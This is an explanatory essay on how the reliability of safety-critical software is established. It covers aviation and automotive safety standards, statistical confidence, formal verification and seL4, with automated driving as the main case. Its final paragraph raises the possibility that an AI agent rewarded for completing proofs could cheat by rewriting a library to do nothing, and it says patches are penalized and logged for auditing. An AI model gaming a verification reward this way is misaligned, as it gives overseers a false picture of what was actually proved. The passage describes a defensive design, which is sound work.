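# How the reliability of safety-critical software is established: verification, testing and deployment evidence, with automated driving as the main case

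## What a reliability claim about safety-critical software says

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, shuts down nuclear reactors, delivers measured doses of drugs to patients and, in a growing number of cities, drives cars without a human driver. Before such a system enters service, its makers and regulators need evidence that it will seldom fail dangerously. They gather some of this evidence before release, from development records, mathematical proofs, tests and simulation. The rest, called deployment evidence, comes from the system in service and includes its hours or miles of use, its failures, its crashes and operators' incident reports.

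A reliability claim summarizes this evidence as a number with conditions attached. A complete claim might be that a function will fail dangerously no more than once in ten million hours in a specified environment, with 95% confidence. Each part of that claim needs explaining, starting with the idea that software can have a failure rate at all.

### Fixed faults and random failures

Software doesn't fatigue or wear out as mechanical parts do, and a program that receives the same input in the same internal state will do the same thing again. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli write that software reliability is, to that extent, meaningless, because a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. They then rightly calculate failure probabilities anyway.

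A fault is a defect in the software or its specification, whether or not it has yet caused harm. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its use requires. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, attributes the randomness of failures to the inputs. Nobody knows when the next input that triggers a given fault will arrive, so nobody knows when the next failure will come. Engineers traditionally call hardware breakdowns "random" and software failures "systematic". Littlewood considers these terms very misleading, because "systematic" describes only how a fault turns into a failure, and the timing is uncertain for both hardware and software. Repeating the same input does not always reproduce a software failure either, because some failures depend on what other programs on the same computer were doing.

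Butler and Finelli model this simply by assuming that each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure. The chance of at least one failure in n inputs is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of failure within t hours is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt), which is the formula for a component that fails at random with a constant failure rate of Kp per hour. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of exposure. A flight-control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight to one in a billion, p must be no larger than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

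Some software faults cause failures far more often than others. Littlewood reproduces data that E. N. Adams published in 1984 on nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults were in the rarest class, and each of these would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A program with many faults can therefore fail far less often than a program with only one.

A reactor protection system has to act only when a temperature or pressure leaves its permitted range. The right measure for such systems is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when it has to act, rather than an hourly failure rate. Littlewood gives a limit of one failure per 1,000 demands for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, and, as an hourly requirement, 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for aircraft flight control.

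Both measures depend on who is using the software, and where. Suppose a navigation program crashes whenever an aircraft crosses the 180th meridian. The same code will have a failure rate of zero for an airline that flies only within Europe and about one a day for an airline that crosses the Pacific daily. Engineers call the probability distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use its operational profile. A stated failure rate is incomplete without one. Littlewood warns that reliability models cannot use test results from one environment to predict how reliable the program will be in another, which matters a good deal for cars.

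### Meeting the specification and being safe

Engineers record what the software has to do in a requirements specification. Verification means checking that the software meets this specification, by review, analysis, proof or test. Validation means checking that the specification and the finished system meet the real need in the real environment. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter on how standards define the two words, illustrates the difference with two companies. One sells a box that performs a certain task, and verifies that it does. The other is building a larger system that needs the task done, and validates the box by checking that it still performs the task under the conditions inside that system.

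In practice, the terms are used less consistently. In IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, validating software means confirming that it satisfies the written safety requirements. If the people who wrote those requirements overlooked a situation, the software can pass both verification and validation and still behave badly in that situation. According to the chapter, the standard vocabulary has no word for this case.

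Software can be reliable and still unsafe. Suppose the specification for an automatic braking system lists vehicles and people on foot, and the system brakes for every one of them for years. It is almost perfectly reliable by that specification, but it is dangerous if the specification overlooks people in wheelchairs. Hitting someone in a wheelchair would not be a failure under the written specification, but it would be one under a wider definition based on what the system's use requires. The wider definition is the useful one for safety, since a crash record will include the collision whether or not anybody foresaw it.

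A system can also be unreliable but safe. An airliner's seat-back screen can freeze on every flight without endangering anyone. The US aviation regulator's guidance on airliner systems, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), treats entertainment equipment accordingly. Manufacturers need only show that, working or broken, it does not interfere with equipment that safety depends on or create a hazard such as fire or electric shock.

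### How reliable is reliable enough?

Civil aviation has the best-known target. FAA guidance sets it at an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less per flight hour for each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. In the 1960s the British authorities certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. This left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes together. Analysing every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred such failure conditions and allowed each one 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure has not changed since. The FAA does not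 regard it as a goal for the accident rate, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule if experience shows that the condition can occur. The rule also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe. For mistakes in complex software, where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, the guidance relies on disciplined development instead of a calculated probability.

IEC 61508 covers a wider range of industries and has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers assign a level according to the risk the function has to control, and each level has a numerical band.

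| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, for systems that act rarely | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems that act often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The columns differ by a factor of ten thousand, roughly the number of hours in a year. This makes sense because the per-demand column applies to systems that face no more than one demand a year. The strictest hourly band ends at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the same figure as the aircraft target. Butler and Finelli call any failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability". This is now usually called ultra-high reliability, and testing alone cannot feasibly demonstrate it.

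Road deaths are measured, so reliability claims about automated driving can be compared with an existing fatality rate. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that there were 36,640 traffic deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). Its latest figure is 1.02 for the first half of 2026 (*Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). The rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, and the second half of that year was deadlier, so the full-year rate for 2026 may well be higher than 1.02.

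A rate of 1.10 means one death in about 91 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, this is one in three million hours of driving, about 300 times the aircraft figure. The comparison is loose because the road rate counts deaths from every cause, including drunk driving, while the aircraft number applies to one way in which one aircraft's systems can fail. Road death rates also vary widely by state, from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico in NHTSA's estimates for 2025. This matters because the human driver is becoming the official standard of comparison. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that systems are expected to match or exceed a competent human driver. That wording does not specify which human driver or which roads.

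### Two meanings of "95% confidence"

Suppose a reactor protection system must fail less often than once in 1,000 demands, and it has handled 3,000 realistic demands without a failure. If its true probability of failure per demand were one in 1,000, the probability of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true probability of failure were higher, seeing no failures would be even less likely. A classical statistician therefore reports 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement. According to Littlewood's figures, 99% confidence would take about 4,600 failure-free demands.

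The 95% here describes the test: a system that misses the requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing. Butler and Finelli call the chance of accepting a bad system the β error and the chance of rejecting a good one the α error. Neither is the probability that the particular system being tested is good. In classical statistics, that system's probability of failure is a fixed, unknown number, so it makes no sense to assign a probability to its value.

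Bayesian statistics does attach a probability to the reliability claim itself. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a belief held before the test, and revises it using the evidence. Suppose for simplicity that the system can only be good, failing once in 10,000 demands, or bad, failing once in 1,000. A good system gets through 3,000 demands without failure 74% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time, so a test with no failures multiplies the odds in favour of "good" by about fifteen. An assessor who began at even odds ends up 94% sure that the system is good. A sceptic who began at 10% ends at 62%, and an optimist who began at 90% ends at 99%. The classical confidence level is 95% for all three, because it doesn't depend on prior belief.

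Regulators usually want a probability about the particular system they are assessing, which the Bayesian figure provides. However, assessors with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same test. The classical figure needs no prior, but readers routinely mistake it for the Bayesian one. A claim of "95% confidence" is therefore hard to interpret until its author says which kind it is and, if it is Bayesian, where the prior came from.

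A Bayesian calculation can also give the probability that a system will run without failure for some future period. Littlewood cites a result he obtained with Lorenzo Strigini. If a system has run for some number of hours without failure, an assessor who knows nothing else about it can give it only a 50:50 chance of running for the same number of hours again without failure.

### Level 4 and the operational design domain

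*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels: none (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full (5). From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software perform the whole driving task within stated limits and are together called an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request. FAME's *Level 4* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, explains that a Level 4 system also handles the fallback, so the user is not expected to intervene. If a sensor breaks or fog comes down, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop. Waymo's driverless taxis work at this level.

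An SAE level describes the role that the designers gave the system, not how safe the system is. SAE International explicitly distinguishes this role from actual performance. A Level 4 system that drives badly is still a Level 4 system, just as a motorist who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

The stated limits form the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples, a feature for traffic jams on freeways and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The operational profile describes how often each condition within the ODD occurs. Two fleets can share an ODD and have quite different profiles if one works mostly at night. An operator can also expand the ODD by adding freeways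 or a snowy city, and can replace the software overnight. Littlewood's conservative advice for safety-critical programs is to treat each fixed version as a new program and count only the failure-free running since that fix.

A passenger who gets into an automated car tomorrow is relying on a claim about future use. That claim is difficult to support because a proof covers only behaviour that somebody thought to specify, and a service record covers only conditions that the system has already met, usually under earlier versions of the software. How far can verification and deployment evidence, separately or together, support such a claim?

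## Standards and evidence about how the software was made

Nobody can determine a finished program's failure rate just by inspecting it, so much of the evidence regulators see before release concerns how the developers worked. The main standards all start with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways each function could go wrong and how badly people could be hurt. This analysis determines the software's integrity level, which in turn determines the required development and checking activities and which of these need someone independent of the development team. An assessor then examines the resulting plans, review notes, test results and change records as evidence.

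### DO-178C: objectives for aircraft software

Aviation authorities around the world use DO-178C (2011) to judge the software in civil aircraft. It replaced DO-178B (1992), but most research on the standard's effectiveness concerns the older version. The hazard analysis comes earlier, under separate guidance for the whole aircraft. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the example of a fire in the cargo hold. Designers can add a system that automatically detects and suppresses the fire, but they then have to consider that it might do nothing during a fire or go off when there is none. Rushby notes that a function that acts wrongly or unexpectedly is often more dangerous than one that stops working.

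The worst condition that a software failure could lead to determines the design assurance level (DAL), from A to E. The numbers of objectives below come from *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014).

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Target for that effect, per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
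| B | Hazardous, such as a large loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | None required | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 |

An objective specifies what the developers must achieve and leaves the method to them. One objective is to show by review and analysis that the software's high-level requirements satisfy the functional, performance and safety requirements of the system around it. Developers must also be able to trace each requirement to the code and tests that correspond to it. Level A has the strictest requirement for structural coverage, a measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At each level from A to D, people independent of the developers must carry out some of the checks.

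*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes three roles in this process. Manufacturers and their suppliers produce the evidence, evaluators check it at four stages of development, and the certification authority oversees the evaluators. In the United States, many evaluators work for the company whose software they are checking, with the FAA's approval. The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, not software by itself, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems.

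Developers of Level A software must meet 71 objectives, nearly all of which concern whether the software is correct. They do not have to demonstrate a failure rate, because the probabilities in the table apply to the aircraft.

### IEC 61508: tables of techniques

IEC 61508 is more specific about methods. Its tables list development and checking techniques and grade each one for every safety integrity level (SIL). For instance, writing the requirements in a formal, mathematical notation has no recommendation at SIL 1, is "recommended" at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and is "highly recommended" at SIL 4. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique must justify the omission to the assessor.

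Some entries are much vaguer than others. A reliability block diagram is a particular calculation, whereas "formal methods" covers a large family of mathematical techniques that can take a little work or a great deal. Two teams can therefore satisfy the same entry by doing very different things.

Engineers can calculate a failure rate for hardware from component data and compare it with the numerical band for the SIL, but for software they mostly follow the tables. According to *The Use of Formal Methods*, this is partly because statistical methods cannot yet assess software at anything near the required level. An annex to Part 7 of IEC 61508 does accept statistical arguments about software based on operating history, but Daniels and Tudor point out that DO-178C rejects such techniques.

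### ISO 26262: working out an ASIL

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales, then use a table to convert the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL).

Suppose a fault in an electric power-steering system could swing the front wheels sideways on a motorway. The crash could kill people, so the severity is S3. Motorway driving takes up more than a tenth of driving time, so the exposure is E4. Fewer than 90% of drivers could correct the swerve in time, so the controllability is C3. Each rating is the highest on its scale, and together they give ASIL D, the strictest level.

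Adding the three digits gives the same answer as the table. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. If the fault could have an effect only in a situation that takes up 1% to 10% of driving time, the exposure would fall to E3 and the level to C. The probability of the fault itself is not part of the calculation, because the ASIL measures how much care the function needs rather than how reliable it is.

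*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarizes the evidence that developers must then provide. It includes written safety requirements for the software, checks on each unit and on the assembled program, and reasons for trusting the development tools and any reused components. The ASIL determines how rigorous and independent this work must be.

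An alert driver can handle many steering and braking faults, which lowers the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) assigned to those faults. Passengers in a driverless car can't take over, so engineers will often have to assign C3, the least controllable class, to faults that would have been C1 or C2 with a driver.

### Harm without a faulty component

ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, but a car can also hit someone when nothing has malfunctioned in that sense. Suppose a man crosses the road carrying a large sheet of plywood. The perception software learned to recognize pedestrians from examples that included almost nobody carrying plywood, so it classifies him as a stationary sign. The car hits him, even though its cameras and computer work perfectly and the program runs exactly as its designers intended.

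ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers look for conditions that could defeat the sensors or algorithms, such as low sun, unusual loads or odd road layouts. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. The aim is to make both the known and unknown hazardous groups small, though the unknown group is harder to reduce. This work continues after release.

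ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components built with artificial intelligence. These components need separate treatment because much of their behaviour comes from training data rather than from a programmer's instructions. The training data therefore serve partly as a specification, and a gap in them can be as dangerous as a missing requirement.

Committees have also begun work on third editions of two older standards, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, whose second editions date from 2018 and 2010. Salako and Muhammad still give the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 as the baseline for production vehicles. In aviation, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint group in 2019 to write ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aircraft products that use machine learning. DO-178C fits these products badly because a reviewer can trace a line of conventional code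 to the requirement it serves, but usually can't do the same for an individual number inside a neural network.

### Does good process predict a low failure rate?

A standard can organize the work sensibly without justifying any particular failure rate. Safety targets are failure rates, but the evidence is about correctness, and the higher levels only require more of that evidence. Rushby calls this mismatch a conundrum. It isn't obvious how additional reviews reduce a failure rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹.

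Engineers still need a failure rate for software, because it is one component in a larger risk calculation. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows how an invented rate can misdirect their effort. In its example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and a separate component can cause the same accident by itself. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the separate component 10⁻⁵. A common approach is to give the software an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the backed-up pair look almost perfect, so engineers work on the separate component. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the software, the pair fails together at about 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate of the separate component, so they have been improving the wrong part.

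The fullest review of the evidence is *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), written by a committee of the US National Research Council. It concluded that there is "no scientific basis" for the claim, implied by some certification schemes, that following the processes for the highest safety integrity level (SIL) gives confidence in less than one failure per billion hours. Factory quality control works because a stable process produces many near-identical items, so a sample is informative about the rest. Software teams rarely make the same thing twice, and even an excellent organization can produce a seriously flawed program.

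Without disciplined records, nobody can show that the program in the aircraft is the one the engineers tested. The National Research Council committee therefore treats rigorous process as necessary for making other evidence credible, but not as evidence of dependability itself.

The most direct test the National Research Council's committee found came from Andy German and Gavin Mooney, who used static analysis, which examines code without running it, on software already certified to Level A or Level B of DO-178B. The council reports that they found no discernible difference between the levels in the anomalies that remained, many of which were serious, safety-related defects. The programming language seems to have mattered more. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) cites German's results for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft, where code in C had consistently high anomaly rates and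 code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, had the lowest.

This casts doubt on the idea that each level reduces failures a hundredfold, but does not refute it, because the remaining anomalies may be of a kind that rarely causes failures. Levels A and B also share nearly all their objectives, so comparing them provides little evidence of what would happen without the standard.

In computer security, Microsoft put Windows 2000 through a costly evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. For Windows Server 2003, the company added analysis of likely attacks and automated code checks during development. Windows Server 2003 had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities in use, even before it had been through the same evaluation. These figures come from one company, and deliberate attacks differ from hazards such as weather and traffic. Still, the figures show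 that certification can miss the practices that do most to reduce defects.

### No number follows from compliance

Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, observes that DO-178B gives neither a failure rate for compliant software nor a degree of confidence in one. IEC 61508 does attach rates to its safety integrity levels (SILs), but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it "astonishing" that its users had never agreed on what compliance with a SIL entitles them to claim. Most of the information that could settle the matter is not collected. For example, nobody systematically records how often a property that engineers had "proved" turns out to be false.

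In practice, experts supply the number by judgment. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Its builders submitted evidence about production quality, extensive static analysis and tests. The regulators were not confident enough in the original figure, but they accepted one failure in 1,000. The station got its licence after assessors judged the separate, hardwired backup to be ten times better than they had previously thought, which kept the combined target at one in ten million. Littlewood praises the regulators as honest and extremely competent. But they reasoned informally, taking a claim they only partly believed, weakening it by a factor of ten that no standard specified, and treating the weaker claim as true.

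Littlewood and Strigini suggest a better way to interpret compliance. Most of the recommended practices aim to prevent, remove or rule out faults, so they are evidence that a program may have no dangerous faults, and only indirectly evidence about how often it fails. On this view, meeting more objectives should raise an assessor's confidence that the program is free of such faults. This at least gives a reason for higher levels to require more objectives, although someone still has to work out how much confidence each objective deserves.

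### How much credit does DO-178 deserve?

Defenders of the standards can point to aviation. In 2014 Daniels counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service and found no losses in passenger service that investigators had attributed to software failure. Littlewood cites an after-the-fact estimate of about one failure per ten million hours for each aircraft software system. Software has also prevented crashes. Rushby credits improved ground-proximity warnings with largely eliminating accidents in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground, which once accounted for half of all aviation deaths.

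However, the accident record depends on what counts as a software failure. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in heavy winds. Its software kept reverse thrust off because the sensors did not yet indicate that the aircraft was on the ground, and the aircraft overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software met its specification, so the accident doesn't count against it, though a passenger would reasonably call it a software failure. The same disagreement arises over the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a false sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

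Rushby's review of aircraft incidents similarly found that essentially all the software failures came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. This is quite good evidence that DO-178B achieves its main purpose, which is to make the code match the requirements. It is much weaker evidence that the standard makes the requirements themselves safe.

Rushby also tries to quantify the standard's contribution. The chance that a program fails is at most the chance that it is imperfect multiplied by the chance that an imperfect program fails, where "imperfect" means that it could ever cause a safety failure, including one due to bad requirements. Rushby doesn't believe that only one Level A program in a billion is imperfect, which is what a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would imply if every imperfect program were certain to fail. Known incidents suggest an overall failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour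 or worse, and the extensive testing of whole aircraft might plausibly hold the chance that imperfect software fails to 10⁻³. That leaves the standard to hold the chance that a program is imperfect to about 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000.

Rushby acknowledges that this calculation is rough, and even 10⁻⁴ may be too optimistic. Littlewood cites an estimate of 1.4 safety-critical faults per thousand lines in the C-130J's software. If certified programs commonly contain faults like these, much of the good record must be because the faults are rarely triggered or because something else catches them.

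Sometimes a pilot keeps a software failure from causing an accident. In 2005, the crew of a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur received warnings that the aircraft was both flying too fast and about to stall. An accelerometer had failed, and because of a software flaw, the unit that used it did not recheck its status after a restart. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth. Daniels worries that aviation has relied on automation less than people suppose, which would make the software seem more reliable than it is.

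Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, give another reason for finding the argument from aviation's history unconvincing. Careful developers might both comply with the standard and write safe software, and perhaps they would write safe software without complying. Several participants at a workshop the two NASA researchers organized thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe systems if the standards disappeared. Aviation also has suppliers with experience, manufacturers who watch them closely, slow changes in design and thorough accident investigations. Nobody has separated the effects of these from the effect of DO-178.

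Daniels proposed starting with an experiment in which one team would verify existing open-source software to Level D, while another would take it through Levels C, B and A in turn. Counting the defects found and measuring the effort at each step would show what each level adds. The experiment wouldn't measure failure rates in service, but it would test the objectives separately from the aviation industry's other practices.

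DO-178 seems to deserve a substantial part of the credit for aviation's success in implementing requirements correctly. The record does not support crediting it with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, and it supports even weaker claims about the same kind of process in a driverless car. Strigini (2025) questions whether an equally stringent regime for automated cars should reassure the public. The doubt is reasonable because these cars depend on perception software whose requirements are hard to write down, their designs change quickly, and they have no pilot to disconnect the autopilot.

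Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, argues that because process evidence is weak, developers should state the critical properties of their system and provide direct evidence that it has them. For a radiotherapy machine, such a property would be that the patient never receives an excessive dose. Testing can supply some of this evidence, but it leaves most possible inputs untried, so Jackson and the National Research Council also want analysis of the program itself, including mathematical proof where feasible.

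## Formal proof that code meets its specification

A mathematical proof can cover every input a program could receive, just as a proof about even numbers doesn't have to check each one. It requires a specification written in mathematical terms and a mathematical model of how the programming language or processor behaves. The theorem is that the program will always satisfy the specification if it runs as the model describes. A tool usually breaks this theorem into many smaller statements called proof obligations. People or other software prove them, and a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic.

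### A routine that averages two altitudes

Suppose an aircraft has two altimeters and a routine that averages their readings in feet. The computer stores numbers in 16 bits, so it can't hold anything above 65,535, and larger results wrap round and start again from zero. The routine adds the two readings, a and b, divides by two and drops any fraction:

average = (a + b) / 2

The specification has two parts. The precondition, which must hold before the routine runs, is that a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 50,000. The postcondition, which must hold afterwards, is that the result is within one foot of the true average.

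This routine passes every test on the ground and in flight up to 32,767 feet. At 35,000 feet the sum is 70,000, which wraps round to 4,464, so the routine reports an altitude of 2,232 feet.

An engineer trying to prove the routine correct would find the problem without leaving the ground. One proof obligation is that a + b never exceeds 65,535 for any readings that the precondition allows. It is false, because the sum can reach 100,000. The engineer can repair the routine by halving each reading before adding:

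average = a/2 + b/2

Each half is now at most 25,000, so the sum is at most 50,000 and always fits. Each division drops at most half a foot, so the result is at most one foot too low. These two short arguments cover all 2.5 billion pairs of readings. A fast computer could also test that many pairs, but a routine with three 32-bit inputs has about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

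The repaired routine can still give a pilot the wrong altitude. If one altimeter breaks at 35,000 feet and reads zero, the routine will return 17,500 feet, as its specification requires.

### Deductive proof, model checking and abstract interpretation

The argument about the altitude routine is a deductive proof, in which people and tools reason from the code to the specification. The builders of Paris metro line 14, which has run without drivers since it opened in 1998, used a deductive technique called the B method for its safety-critical software. They started from an abstract specification, added detail in stages until they had code, and proved that each stage satisfied the one before. The software had about 86,000 lines of Ada and required nearly 28,000 proofs. Its developers reported that they found no faults in the proved code during later testing or the first years of service.

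A model checker instead explores every state that a finite model of the system can reach. If it finds a state that breaks a required property, it prints the sequence of steps leading there, which helps engineers fix the design. Engineers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins used model checking on software that decides what appears on each cockpit screen. One property was that the cursor must never be on a failed screen. By checking hundreds of such properties, they found 98 errors in early versions of the design. Model checking is difficult because the number of states grows quickly. A system of 20 on-off switches has about a million combinations, and one with 40 has about a trillion.

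Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with something simpler, such as a range. A tool of this kind would calculate that a + b in the first version of the altitude routine lies between 0 and 100,000, and would warn of a possible overflow. It would find a range of 0 to 50,000 in the repaired version and give no warning. Nobody has to write a proof by hand, but the tool can raise false alarms because ranges leave out information. For example, if x lies between 0 and 10, simple range arithmetic puts x − x between −10 and 10, although it is always zero.

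Astrée is an abstract interpreter that Airbus has used on its flight software. In 2003 it proved in under an hour and a half that the primary flight-control program of the A340, with 132,000 lines of C, contained no run-time errors such as overflows or divisions by zero. The proof does not show that the program sends the right commands to the control surfaces.

Manufacturers can use all three techniques as certification evidence under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C published in 2011. They have to justify every assumption and show that their method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. Formal analysis can then replace some reviews and tests, but not all of them, because only tests on the real computer can reveal a difference between that computer and the model.

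### What the proofs of seL4 assume

seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps other programs apart. A car maker could use one to stop a fault in the entertainment system from corrupting the braking software. The original verified version had about 8,700 lines of C. According to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, the kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

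The proof shows that the C code always behaves as the kernel's abstract specification requires. This rules out classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. For some processors, a further proof covers the compiled binary, so users do not have to trust the compiler.

All of this depends on assumptions, which the developers set out unusually clearly in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

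- The assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
- The hardware works as the model describes. Nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold temporary copies of data and memory addresses.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state.
- The developers thought of every condition needed for virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs, to behave normally while the kernel itself is running. The proof checker can't detect a condition that they missed.
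- No other device overwrites the kernel through direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the processor.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which they could. The developers know that it doesn't, because it omits leaks through timing.

The proofs also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker works. The developers consider errors in either much less likely than errors in the assumptions about the machine.

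Some of these assumptions are the user's responsibility. An engineer who adds a camera that writes directly to memory has to verify the camera's device driver too, or the proof no longer applies to the car. The seL4 project also warns that not every property is proved for every processor and configuration. A proof about software also can't prevent a cosmic ray from flipping a bit in memory.

### Bugs in verified software

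Two studies tested how well such proofs hold up by looking for bugs in software that other researchers had already verified.

In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published the results of testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

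One of those compilers was CompCert, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Its developers had proved that the translation preserves the meaning of the source program. The Utah team found bugs in CompCert, but outside the proved part. Some were in the front end, which reads the source code and was unverified at the time. Two others arose because the model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert could generate an instruction that the processor cannot represent. The next tool in the chain caught the mistake. Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, where optimization takes place, but none in those of CompCert. By early 2011, it could no longer make the development version produce wrong code, after about six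 processor-years of testing.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, which run on several machines and have to stay consistent when a machine or connection fails. The team found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools, which could report success after the prover had crashed. The team found no bugs in the distributed protocols, which were the hard part and the main subject of the proofs.

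This is much better evidence than any available for the process standards, where researchers found no discernible difference between software at Levels A and B. Both studies found faults at the edges of the proved parts but not within them, so an assessor should concentrate any remaining tests at those edges. However, the studies counted bugs and did not measure how often they would cause failures in use. A proof therefore gives an assessor strong reason to believe that a program has no faults of certain kinds, but someone must still judge how likely it is that all the proof's assumptions hold.

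### AI-written proofs for 123 libraries

Few companies will spend twenty person-years verifying a small program, so for decades formal proof was limited to a few critical systems. The effort required has now fallen sharply. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

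The team avoided writing specifications by reusing fuzz tests, which many open-source projects already maintain. These small programs feed a library random data to try to make it crash. Lim and colleagues explain how the team turned each test into a theorem. The team compiled the library and its fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a fairly simple instruction set. The compiler added checks that turn an invalid memory access into a visible crash. A tool then combined this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generated the statement that the program never crashes. Claude wrote a proof of that statement in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant, and Rocq checked it.

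When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version instead. An AI agent rewarded for finishing proofs could cheat by rewriting a library to do nothing, so that it never crashes. The system therefore penalizes patches and logs them all for auditing. The project uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes can trigger and that random testing is unlikely to reach.

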